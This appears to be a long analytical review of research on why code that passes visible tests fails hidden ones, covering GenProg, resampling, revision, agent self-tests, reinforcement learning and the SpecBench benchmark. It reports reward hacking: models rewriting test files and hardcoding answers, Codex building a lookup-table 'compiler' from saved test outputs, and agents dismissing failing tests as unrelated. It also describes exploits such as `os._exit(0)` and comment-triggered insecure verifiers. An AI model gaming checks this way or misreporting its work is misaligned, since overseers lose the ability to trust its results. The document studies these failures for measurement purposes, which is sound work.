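GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large programs such as the PHP and Python interpreters. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined all 414 patches behind this result. Only 110 produced the right output on every visible test, and only 5 of those were correct, covering two of the 105 bugs.

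The other 304 patches had passed the tests because of faults in the scripts that ran them. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. The script that tested PHP was written in PHP and run by the patched interpreter. If a patch made the interpreter crash, the script crashed too, and the software that read the result accepted the patch because it ignored the part of the exit code that records a crash.

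This is close to the `os._exit(0)` trick described earlier. If a language model wrote such a line, an investigator could reasonably suspect deliberate gaming, but GenProg produced much the same result by making random edits and keeping the ones that scored well.

Of the 110 patches that actually passed the visible tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of the program or making a function return early. Often only one test exercised the feature that contained the bug, so removing the feature made that test pass and no other test fail. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check for numbers too large for the program to handle. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Another set of patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

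Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a repair program that can do almost nothing except remove functionality. Kali passed the visible tests for 27 of the bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and produced correct patches for three, compared with two. Passing the visible tests is therefore poor evidence of a repair, since a program that does little except remove functionality passed them more often than one meant to repair bugs.

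The researchers also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests to catch those too, GenProg found no patches. The stronger tests closed the gap by rejecting wrong patches, but they did not lead GenProg to any more correct ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg's edits could seldom have produced a correct patch. A later system considered a wider range of edits that included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches.

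### Drawing samples until one passes

A language model can replace the random edits. In resampling, the model repeatedly writes programs for the same task, without seeing how earlier ones did, until one passes the visible tests. This doesn't push the model to fit the tests, because they are used only to choose which program to keep.

Stroebl and colleagues studied resampling with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the visible suite and the EvalPlus tests as the hidden one. On HumanEval, they used 200 programs per task from most models and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing program. On MBPP, they used at least 50 per task. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the EvalPlus tests, regardless of which model wrote it. They dropped these tasks because this pattern suggested faulty tests.

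Resampling has an accuracy ceiling. Suppose that each program a model writes for a task is correct with probability r, and is wrong but passes the visible tests with probability f. The visible tests reject everything else. The first program they accept is then correct with probability

r / (r + f)

Having a model write more programs makes it more likely that at least one will pass the visible tests, but doesn't change the probability that a passing program is correct.

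Stroebl and colleagues also give a simplified version of their HumanEval results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They treat 58% of the tasks as easy, where each program has an 87% chance of being correct, and 42% as hard, where the chance is 13%. The visible tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the hidden tests classify every program correctly, these figures give the following results.

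| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a visible pass | Tasks with a correct program | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 11 |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 21 |
| 10 | 99% | 71% | 28 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% | 28 |

Resampling more than doubles the gap, although the model never changes. It raises accuracy from 56% to 72%, but it raises the visible pass rate about twice as much. This is the selection effect from the earlier example of a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs, and harder tasks make it worse. The model solves most of the easy tasks on its first attempt, so nearly all later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program is more likely to be a false positive (22%) than correct (13%).

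The same arithmetic helps explain why weaker models had more false positives. If the visible tests accept a quarter of wrong programs, about 4% of accepted programs are wrong when the model is right 87% of the time, and 63% are wrong when it is right 13% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models also understand the tasks less well, and describe these models' programs as fragile solutions that "exploit the limitations of the unit tests". The experiment can't show that the programs exploit the tests, however, because weaker models would have more false positives even if every wrong program were an honest mistake.

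In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even ignoring the compute used for the attempts. The false positive rate rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

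They also read ten of the false positives and found ordinary faults. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, which didn't affect the visible test results because those tests used only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs.

False positives, which passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, also followed the prompt's style instructions less often than correct programs did. These instructions covered things like variable naming style and maximum line length, and no test checked them. Poor style cannot help a program pass a test, so the difference looks more like generally careless work than a strategy for passing.

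### Revising code until a test passes

A model that revises its code against a test gets more information than one whose failed attempts are discarded. Ahmed and colleagues studied revision on the 449 SWE-bench issues described earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempt passed the machine-written visible tests on 229 issues and failed them on the other 220. Of the attempts that passed, 21.8% failed the hidden tests.

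On these 220, the model received the test, the code and the records of the failed run, and changed either the code or the test, since a machine-written test could be wrong. After each change, the system scored the new pair of code and test, giving a third of the points if the test failed on the original code, a third if it passed on the new code, and up to a third for the share of changed lines that the test ran. The system kept the new pair if the score had risen, and repeated the process up to 15 times.

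The revised code passed the visible test on 22 more issues, but it failed the hidden tests on 14 of them (64%), about three times the failure rate for first attempts. These were issues on which the model's code had at first failed the model's own test. They were probably harder, and some of the visible tests were probably wrong, so the higher failure rate may not be due to revision alone.

Counting the net gain from revision avoids this problem. Of the eight revised patches that passed the hidden tests, one had already passed them before revision. Revision also broke the code on two issues that the first attempt had resolved. So it added 22 visible passes but resolved only five more issues overall. With GPT-4o, 22 revised patches also passed the visible test, but 13 of them failed the hidden tests.

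In the Django example from the same study, the visible test never ran the line that returned the placeholder, so the code would have passed whatever the model had put there. More generally, changed lines that the visible test never runs seem to be a warning sign. The visible test ran an average of 95% of the changed lines in Claude's patches that passed both the visible and hidden tests, compared with 90% in those that failed the hidden tests. The difference is small, but a developer can measure the share of changed lines that the visible test runs without having hidden tests.

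Ahmed and colleagues then hid the visible test's code from Claude during revision and told it only whether the test had passed. In another version, they also withheld extra information, such as the line that seemed to contain the bug.

| What Claude saw during revision | Patches that passed the visible test | Of those, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test code and extra information | 22 | 14 (64%) |
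| Pass or fail and extra information | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57%) |

When Claude saw less information about the tests, fewer of its solutions passed the visible ones, but a high share of those that passed still failed the hidden tests. The numbers are too small to tell which version overfitted least. Pass or fail results alone are enough for selection, as they were for the repair programs. The students in Smith and colleagues' study also overfitted when they knew only how many tests they had passed.

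Weak visible tests could explain some of these failures, so the researchers also let the models revise their code against the developers' real tests. Claude's code passed the real tests on 223 issues but failed tests of existing features on 13 of those (5.8%). GPT-4o's code passed the real tests on 194 issues but failed tests of existing features on 22 of those (11.3%).

These rates are not comparable with the 21.8% for machine-written tests, because the tests for new behaviour were no longer hidden. The original code already passed the remaining hidden tests, so the model's own edits caused these failures. When it could see the real tests, Claude resolved 14 more issues, about 3% of the 449.

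### Tests an agent writes for itself

Coding agents often write and run their own tests and stop when those pass. *FeatureArc* measures how well passing these tests predicts passing hidden ones. Its ten agents built 73 features in a total of 263 stages, with each stage extending the agent's earlier code. The agents never saw the hidden test results.

The last test the agent ran passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the last test failed and 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, the hidden pass rate was 68.6% after a passing test and 68.1% after a failing one.

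These comparisons mix easy and hard stages, but the results were similar when the researchers compared different agents on the same stage. The hidden pass rate averaged 52.9% for agents whose last test had passed and 47.9% for those whose last test had failed.

An agent can test every requirement and still miss an error if it misreads a requirement and writes a test that expects the wrong answer. When an agent's tests covered all the stated requirements, its code passed the hidden tests in only 54.9% of stages, compared with 42.1% when its tests covered only some of them.

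Errors from earlier stages made the agents' tests even less reliable. In 713 cases, an agent failed one stage and then finished the next with its own test passing. Only 24.5% of those later stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 71.3% when the previous stage had succeeded.

Over-specified hidden tests could have produced the same pattern, so one of the researchers examined 60 failures that followed neither an earlier failure nor a gap in the agent's own testing. In 34 cases, the specification stated the requirement that the code first failed, and in another 12 it implied the requirement. In the remaining 14, the code that the agent started with implied it. None of the 60 failures depended on information that the agent lacked.

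The agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 367 stages the last test failed, and in 321 of those the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code only 23 times. Some of the explanations may have been right, since code often passed the hidden tests after a failed self-test. But an agent that stops when a test passes and dismisses a test that fails will usually finish with a favourable report, even if its code is faulty.

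### The gap during reinforcement learning

Search and revision use test results to select or revise code without changing the model. Reinforcement learning also uses test results to update the model, so behavior that earned reward on one task can carry over to others. Researchers can track this by scoring every attempt with both the tests that produce the reward and stronger checks that don't influence training.

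*Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment of this kind by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which collected about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploitable grader, called insecure verifiers. One type accepts any program that contains a particular comment. Another calculates the expected answers from the same data it passes to the program, so the program can change the data to a case it can solve. Each problem also has a secure verifier, meant to accept only real solutions, and a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

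The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tracked the average difference between the insecure and secure rewards. In the run they show, this difference rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Across many variations of the training, the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

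Even the small rise overstated the cheating, because some of the insecure verifiers had too few tests and accepted genuine attempts with bugs that the secure verifier caught. EleutherAI reports that such programs accounted for many of the apparent hacks, and that it has since removed some of these cases from the problem set. In a later experiment, the smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, had a high success rate on the "inadequate test coverage" exploit because its genuine attempts often missed edge cases.

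A difference in rewards can also understate a model's ability to cheat, because a model that can cheat may rarely do so unless asked. In the later experiment, EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded on about 35% of problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5% of the time.

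### A task where wrong answers fail unless the model tampers

Khalifa and colleagues avoided the problem of unintentional bugs by choosing a task that a short test can check completely. In their number puzzles, a wrong expression fails the visible test unless the model edits the test or changes the puzzle. They also checked every answer against the original puzzle, but did not use this true score in training. When the visible test score differed from the true score, the model had almost certainly tampered with a file.

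Of eight small models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the same loophole was open to them. A weak grader therefore made a gap possible but not inevitable.

The results changed when the models learned from worked examples first. OpenAI's o4-mini had written about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the visible test, a common way to prepare training data. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated. Stroebl and colleagues had warned that selecting training examples with imperfect tests lets false positives into the data.

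After training on these examples, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then made cheating common, in some cases within 100 training steps. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed the visible test without solving the puzzle 96% of the time. Its true score fell as its visible score rose, so cheating had replaced correct solutions the model could previously find.

To test whether the cheating examples were responsible, the researchers removed them and repeated the reinforcement learning. The model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any version they tried. The visible test and the reward were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the small share of cheating examples.

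The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. An AI monitor flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's visible passes as cheating before this training, and 38% afterwards. The model had learned to rewrite the test file in the number puzzles, but on HumanEval it usually cheated by hardcoding answers.

Penalising tampering reduced the cheating without stopping the model from improving at the puzzles. The cheating changed a file, so a program could detect it by comparing the files before and after, without knowing the correct answer. In ordinary programming tasks, code that returns a fixed list of answers can pass the tests without any tampering, and file comparison would miss this.

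*X-Coder* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on programming-contest problems. Its developers read 700 of the model's programs, four for each of 175 problems, and found suspicious code in 60. Of these, 56 contained the answers to sample inputs, and the other four gave a constant or a crude guess. The training reward was the fraction of tests passed, so a program that handled only the sample inputs could earn some reward if those inputs were among the tests.

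Of the 60 programs with code that suggested hardcoding or guessing, 59 failed every hidden test. The one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, so it didn't need its stored answers. But failing the hidden tests was still weak evidence of hardcoding or guessing, because 75 of the 134 programs that did not pass contained no suspicious code.

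## The claim that the gap measures reward hacking: SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues, who published SpecBench in May 2026, treat the gap between visible and hidden pass rates on large programs as a measurement of reward hacking. Similar reasoning worked for Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, where a high visible score with a low true score almost always meant that the model had tampered with a file, but large programs can fail hidden tests for many other reasons.

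### Visible tests of features, hidden tests of combinations

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete system from a written specification and starter code with unfinished functions. The smallest is a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

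The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. In the SQL database task, separate visible tests cover selecting data, joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test might use all four in one query. The specification tells the agent that people will combine features when they use the finished system.

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they paired with several models. A separate search program decided which version of the code the agent should work on next. They compared three search programs:

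- AIDE builds a tree of versions and extends the one with the highest visible score.
- Linear revises a single version repeatedly and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also works in a single line, but keeps the version with the highest visible score.

### The argument step by step

The case for calling the gap reward hacking has four steps:

1. The hidden tests require nothing that the specification and visible tests do not.
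2. A program that meets the specification therefore passes both suites.
3. So a program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones does not meet the specification.
4. An agent that passes the visible tests without meeting the specification has gamed them.

Zhao and colleagues state the first two steps and conclude that a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy", where the proxy is the visible pass rate. They don't state the fourth step, which is the most doubtful.

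SpecBench supports the first step by noting that the reference solutions pass both suites. But a reference solution also passes over-specified tests, as the pylint developers' own fix did.

Aggarwal and Hu's four-point scale helps to distinguish fair combinations from unfair ones. Tests at level 2 add only what a careful reader would infer. Anyone reading a specification for SQL, for example, would expect grouping to work on joined tables. Tests at level 3 require one valid choice among several. For example, a test might require rows in a particular order when the query didn't specify one.

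Some hidden tests don't combine visible features. In the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs. A specification of C implies this requirement, so these tests are compatible with the first step. But an agent could learn little about them from visible tests of arithmetic, pointers and loops.

The second step follows from the first if the hidden tests have no other faults. Its converse is false, because a program can pass both suites and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct. They also write that a gap of zero indicates no hacking, which overlooks programs that fail every test.

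The third step is sound, but an agent can fail to meet a specification without gaming it. Suppose an agent has honestly tried to build the whole database, and its code passes every visible test, but in new situations each feature fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. A hidden test that uses three features then passes with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and one that uses five passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates is therefore about 27 points for three-feature tests and 41 points for five-feature tests.

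One could defend the fourth step by making it true by definition. Zhao and colleagues adopt an account of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, in which optimising a proxy leads away from the true objective, whether or not anyone intends it. But this account is about how the two scores change, while the gap compares them at one moment. If an agent's revisions raise the visible pass rate from 50% to 100% and the hidden pass rate from 40% to 65%, the gap grows from 10 points to 35, even though optimising the proxy has also made the program much better by the true measure.

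In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard to runs that pass a benchmark's tests. They call a pass *unearned* if the solution does not reflect the ability the task was meant to measure. To call it a reward-hacking violation, they also require direct evidence of a mechanism, intent, and relevance to the grade. The first three steps of the SpecBench argument can show that a visible pass was unearned, but pass rates alone cannot provide the evidence of intent.

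Cole and colleagues call the corresponding difference in their engineering benchmark the "deployment gap", a name that doesn't imply gaming. They scored a trial zero if the model had intentionally cheated and the exploit reached the graded work, which changed the scores of only eight of 2,912 trials. They also asked agents to predict their scores on the hidden cases, and the predictions were too high by an average of 21 points. An agent that had knowingly fitted its work to the provided cases would have reason to expect a lower score on the hidden cases, so the predictions suggest that most agents were unaware of the problem, unless they misreported what they expected.

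### What the agents scored

In SpecBench, every model's average visible pass rate was close to 100%, but the hidden pass rates differed widely. Zhao and colleagues write that every model could saturate the visible suite on every task. This cannot be true of every run, because some of the C compilers did not work at all.

When a model passes almost all visible tests, the gap nearly equals the hidden failure rate. For example, a model that passes 98% of visible tests and 60% of hidden ones has a gap of 38 points and a hidden failure rate of 40%. A larger gap for some tasks or models then shows little more than that the code is worse.

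The gap grew with task size, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the number of lines in the reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

SpecBench attributes the increase in the gap on longer tasks to interactions between features, whose number grows faster than the number of visible tests. The test counts support this. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long tasks average 54 for about 45,600, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to about one. With fewer tests per line, an honest agent would also leave more faults undetected.

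Weaker models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that visible pass rates hardly varied with ability while hidden pass rates rose. They suggest that stronger models are better at inferring the design that the specification calls for. Stroebl and colleagues also found more false positives from weaker models, but they used resampling, in which the models received no test results.

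No search program produced consistently smaller gaps. Claude Code's gaps were about 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex had its best hidden pass rate with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

More search did not reliably narrow the gap either. The average gap for the middle half of the runs stayed above zero after every step, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose at later steps. The 90th-percentile gap often rose as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents kept adding fixes for particular features without improving the design that the features shared. That would be overfitting if hidden pass rates fell or did not change, but a gap can also grow when hidden pass rates improve more slowly than visible ones.

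### Showing the agents richer tests

Zhao and colleagues also gave agents visible tests that combined features, while keeping the hidden suite the same. In some runs, these visible tests were about as difficult as the hidden ones. If the gaps came only from a lack of such tests, they should have shrunk.

On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could evidently make the features work together once a test showed that they didn't. But this task has only 11 hidden tests, so a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests.

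The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled with a larger set of tests that had conflicting requirements for closely connected code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, which they take as a sign that the combinations were "genuinely difficult to implement". If so, part of what they call reward hacking is a lack of ability, which better tests or incentives would not remove.

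Changing the visible suite also changes both the visible and hidden pass rates. Harder visible tests can lower the visible pass rate and shrink the gap even if the program is no better. The hidden pass rate alone is a safer guide to whether richer visible tests improved the code.

### A lookup table and a database

The clearest case of gaming in SpecBench is a C compiler that looks up saved outputs instead of compiling programs. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler installed on the machine, and saved their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its compiler calculates a hash (a short code that identifies the text) of each program it is given, looks up the saved output and produces a program that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

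Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE had only the visible scores to compare, so it selected the lookup table, which scored 44 points higher than the compiler on the visible tests and 43 points lower on the hidden ones. This fits Skalse and colleagues' account, because the proxy rose as the true measure fell.

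Selection alone does not explain the result, because Codex had to write the lookup table before AIDE could choose it. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for a compiler to store the outputs of particular test programs, so the code is much better evidence of deliberate gaming than the 97-point gap is.

The SQL database had a gap of 65 points for a different reason. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece passed its own visible tests. But the pieces shared no record of which columns existed or what the user had renamed them. When a query joined an employees table to a departments table and grouped the result by a column from the join, the grouping code could not find the column. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate and attribute it to optimising for each feature's tests separately.

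| Program | Visible | Hidden | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Zhao and colleagues sorted the agents' programs into genuine solutions, isolated features (which work separately but fail together), missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. Isolated features and missed edge cases far outnumbered the exploits, and weaker models produced more programs with isolated features. In describing their method, they define a positive gap as gaming, but after examining the programs they conclude that a large gap more often reflects isolated features.

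### Claude's C Compiler

The last compiler in the table served earlier as a baseline because its gap cannot come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests. Under the four-step argument, that gap would still count as reward hacking.

Accounts of how the compiler was built differ. Zhao and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, working entirely against the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, who ran the project at Anthropic, says 16 agents wrote about 100,000 lines without active human intervention. Carlini used several test suites and later had the agents compile real software, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites.

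It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that contain valid programs, nearly the same as its visible pass rate. The gap came mostly from invalid programs that it accepted, such as ones that called a two-argument function with three arguments or defined a variable twice in the same place.

The project probably never required the compiler to reject such code, since Linux, SQLite and the torture suite are all valid C. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a writer who has built commercial compilers, independently found the same weakness and called it the compiler's major blind spot. The post suggests that the weakness comes from the model's training data, which consists of code that compiles and so contains few of the errors a compiler must catch.

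Independent testing also suggests that the compiler was a genuine attempt with ordinary faults. Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools that test compilers on random programs, reports that in an early trial Claude's C Compiler gave wrong results on 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. He reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the fault. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs with each tool found no more wrong results.

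Regehr points out that the repairs could easily have failed if the compiler had been too specialised to its original tests to handle C in general. No set of 11 small repairs would turn the lookup table into a compiler. He compares the bugs to mistakes that someone might make by implementing C without reading the standard closely. However, his random programs are all valid C, so his results do not show whether the compiler could be repaired to reject invalid code. The results also show that SpecBench's hidden tests miss a lot, since the compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests with valid programs before any of these repairs.

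The agents that worked on the SpecBench task had a much larger median gap, 55 points. Some of it may come from gaming, but the projects had very different resources. Carlini's agents worked for two weeks at a cost of almost $20,000, while a SpecBench search usually took two to four hours. Less finished compilers would probably have larger gaps even if no agent had tried to exploit the tests.

A smaller gap does not mean a better program either. The genuine compiler that AIDE discarded had a smaller gap (10 points) than Claude's C Compiler but passed only about half as many hidden tests.

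### The gap as a measure of overstated quality

Zhao and colleagues count Claude's C Compiler as a case of reward hacking, but they attribute its gap to the structure of its developers' test suite, not to the model's ability or the human oversight. If the structure of a test suite is enough to produce a gap, the gap cannot show that an agent chose to exploit the tests.

Elsewhere, SpecBench makes a weaker claim, that the gap measures how far visible test results can overstate the quality of a program. It needs only the first three steps of the argument, and the paper supports it well. Someone who relied on the SQL database's perfect visible score would be badly misled, whatever the agent had been trying to do.

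The size of the overstatement still depends on which hidden tests the researchers chose. If the hidden suite had half as many invalid programs, and Claude's C Compiler failed the same share of them, its gap would be about 8 points. With twice the current number, the gap would be about 25 points. A company that only compiles finished software might prefer the suite with fewer invalid programs, while a student who relies on error messages might prefer the one with more.

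The right fix also depends on the cause. If the agent wrote features that don't work together, a developer could test more combinations of features or give the agent more time to redesign its code. If the agent wrote a lookup table, the developer would need to restrict what it can read and check the code it submits. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests did little to help detect reward hacking on their own benchmark.

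### GPU kernels and contest problems

Before SpecBench, the same researchers tried a similar approach on programs that agents were supposed to speed up or improve. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) tested three models on 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of small programs, called kernels, that run on graphics processors. It also used 10 contest problems from ALE-Bench, on tasks such as scheduling and packing.

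On KernelBench, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel in training a complete model and timed the whole run. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster in isolation but training was no faster or failed. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its program's score on a few cases, and the researchers checked whether the program also improved on the full hidden set.

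By these definitions, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure but not on the hidden one grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

This definition is closer to Skalse and colleagues' account than the SpecBench gap is, because it depends on whether each measure improved. But it still includes honest failures. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of the training time and an agent doubles the kernel's speed. Training then takes only 1% less time. Ordinary variation in the measurements could hide that improvement, in which case the study would count a real speedup as reward hacking.

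Some kernels were more suspicious. The researchers mention edits that switched off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs in order to learn, or lowered the numerical precision of the whole program. A kernel without gradients may be useless in training, but whether the agent had reason to know this depends on what the task said the kernel was for.

The researchers also tried to reduce the rate by having the model review its work for signs of exploitation. It did this after random steps in some runs and after each improvement in the visible score in others.

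| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench rate | ALE-Bench rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each visible improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Random reviews helped on KernelBench at 15% of steps but not at 10% or 20%. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so some of the effect may be chance. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every improvement was associated with a much higher rate. The label there covers ordinary overfitting to a small set of cases, which a model may not be able to recognise by rereading its own work. The ALE-Bench rates are also very uncertain because they come from only 10 problems.

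*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later used KernelBench to test agents whose code another agent had repeatedly rewritten. The rewriting kept the changes that scored best on hidden evaluations of other tasks. The reward hacking rate on KernelBench fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent the company's engineers had developed.

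These rates are not comparable with the earlier 73.8% because the definition of reward hacking had changed. A kernel now had to be faster in isolation by a minimum of slightly over 2%, and it counted as reward hacking if it crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. A kernel that made training faster could therefore still count as reward hacking. The sample was also small. It had 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, and the final agent's advantage over the engineers' agent amounts to about three of them.

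All the agents in this comparison used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the rate fell either because of the code around the model or by chance. One change was to remind the final agent, in every prompt for new code, that hidden data would determine the score and that general solutions were preferable. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which changes lowered the rate.

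## Experiments that change whether the solver sees the tests

A single gap like SpecBench's combines the effect of seeing the visible tests with every other difference between the two suites. To separate them, researchers can give the same model the same tasks twice, once with the visible tests and once without, and run both suites on its code each time. If the hidden tests are harder, they are harder in both conditions, so the difference in difficulty cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other.

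### One gap minus another

Suppose a model produces the pass rates below. The visible suite keeps its name even in the condition where the researchers withhold it.

| Condition | Visible suite | Hidden suite | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests withheld | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Tests shown | 92% | 64% | 28 |
| Change (points) | +22 | +6 | +16 |

Let V₁ and H₁ be the pass rates on the visible and hidden suites with the tests shown, and V₀ and H₀ the same rates with the tests withheld. The estimated effect of showing the tests is

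(V₁ − H₁) − (V₀ − H₀) = 28 − 12 = 16 points

The 12-point gap is the baseline described earlier, for code written when the solver couldn't see the tests. The bottom row shows that revealing the tests raised the visible pass rate by 22 points but the hidden pass rate by only 6, which is the same 16-point difference.

The other 16 points could come from gaming or from legitimate use of information in the tests. For example, 16% of the visible tests might check dates in a format that the specification never states, while no hidden test involves dates. A model that learns the format from the tests and follows it would gain 16 points legitimately, but a model that can't solve those cases could gain the same 16 points by storing the expected answers. The researchers could tell the two apart by stating the date format in both conditions. The first model would then pass those tests without seeing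 them, while the second would still fail unless it saw them. *ImpossibleBench* isolates gaming differently, using tests that contradict the specification so that no program that follows the specification can pass.

The estimate can also miss gaming. The `os._exit(0)` trick, for example, could close the gap and make the estimate negative.

Real improvement can also make the estimate negative. Suppose seeing the tests corrects a misunderstanding and halves the failures on both suites. If 10% of the visible tests and 40% of the hidden ones failed before, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, and the estimate is −15. The difference in difficulty between the suites cancels only if, apart from any overfitting, seeing the tests raises both pass rates by the same number of points. The change in each suite's pass rate is therefore worth reporting alongside the estimate.

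The revision experiment by Ahmed and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison. When Claude could read the visible test's code rather than only its result, four more patches passed that test, and three more passed both it and the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the number of patches that passed the visible test rose from 17 to 22, and the number that also passed the hidden tests rose from five to nine. Each model therefore produced only one more overfitted patch when it could read the test, but the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. The visible test also wasn't held fixed, because the models could revise it as well as the code. With the test code shown, each model made 22 successful revisions, and Claude had changed the test in four of them and GPT-4o in six.

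### Showing the tests and forbidding their use

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) compared five models on 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python programs that use many software libraries. The tasks have 854 tests, about six each. Each model wrote five programs per task under each of five prompts. The first prompt contained only the task description. The second added all the tests, and the third added about half of them. The fourth and fifth matched the second and third but added an instruction not to use the tests to write the code.

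The table shows each model's pass@1.

| Model | No tests | Half shown | Half shown, use forbidden | All shown | All shown, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 39.9% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 31.1% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 27.0% | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

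Showing the models all the tests more than doubled every model's score, from a range of 15.5–24.4% to 37.2–54.7%. Forbidding the models to use the tests made almost no difference, and four of the five scored slightly higher with the prohibition.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the models disregarded the instruction not to use the tests. The scores support this, but they don't show that the models gamed the tests. A model that has read a test can't easily ignore it when writing code, and the prompt also said that these tests would be used to evaluate the code. The instruction did change how some models wrote. Ministral's programs differed from its no-test programs by an average of 41 added or removed lines when all the tests were shown, compared with 18 when the prompt forbade using them. Most of the extra lines were probably comments or blank lines, since the average length of the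 code without comments differed by less than two lines.

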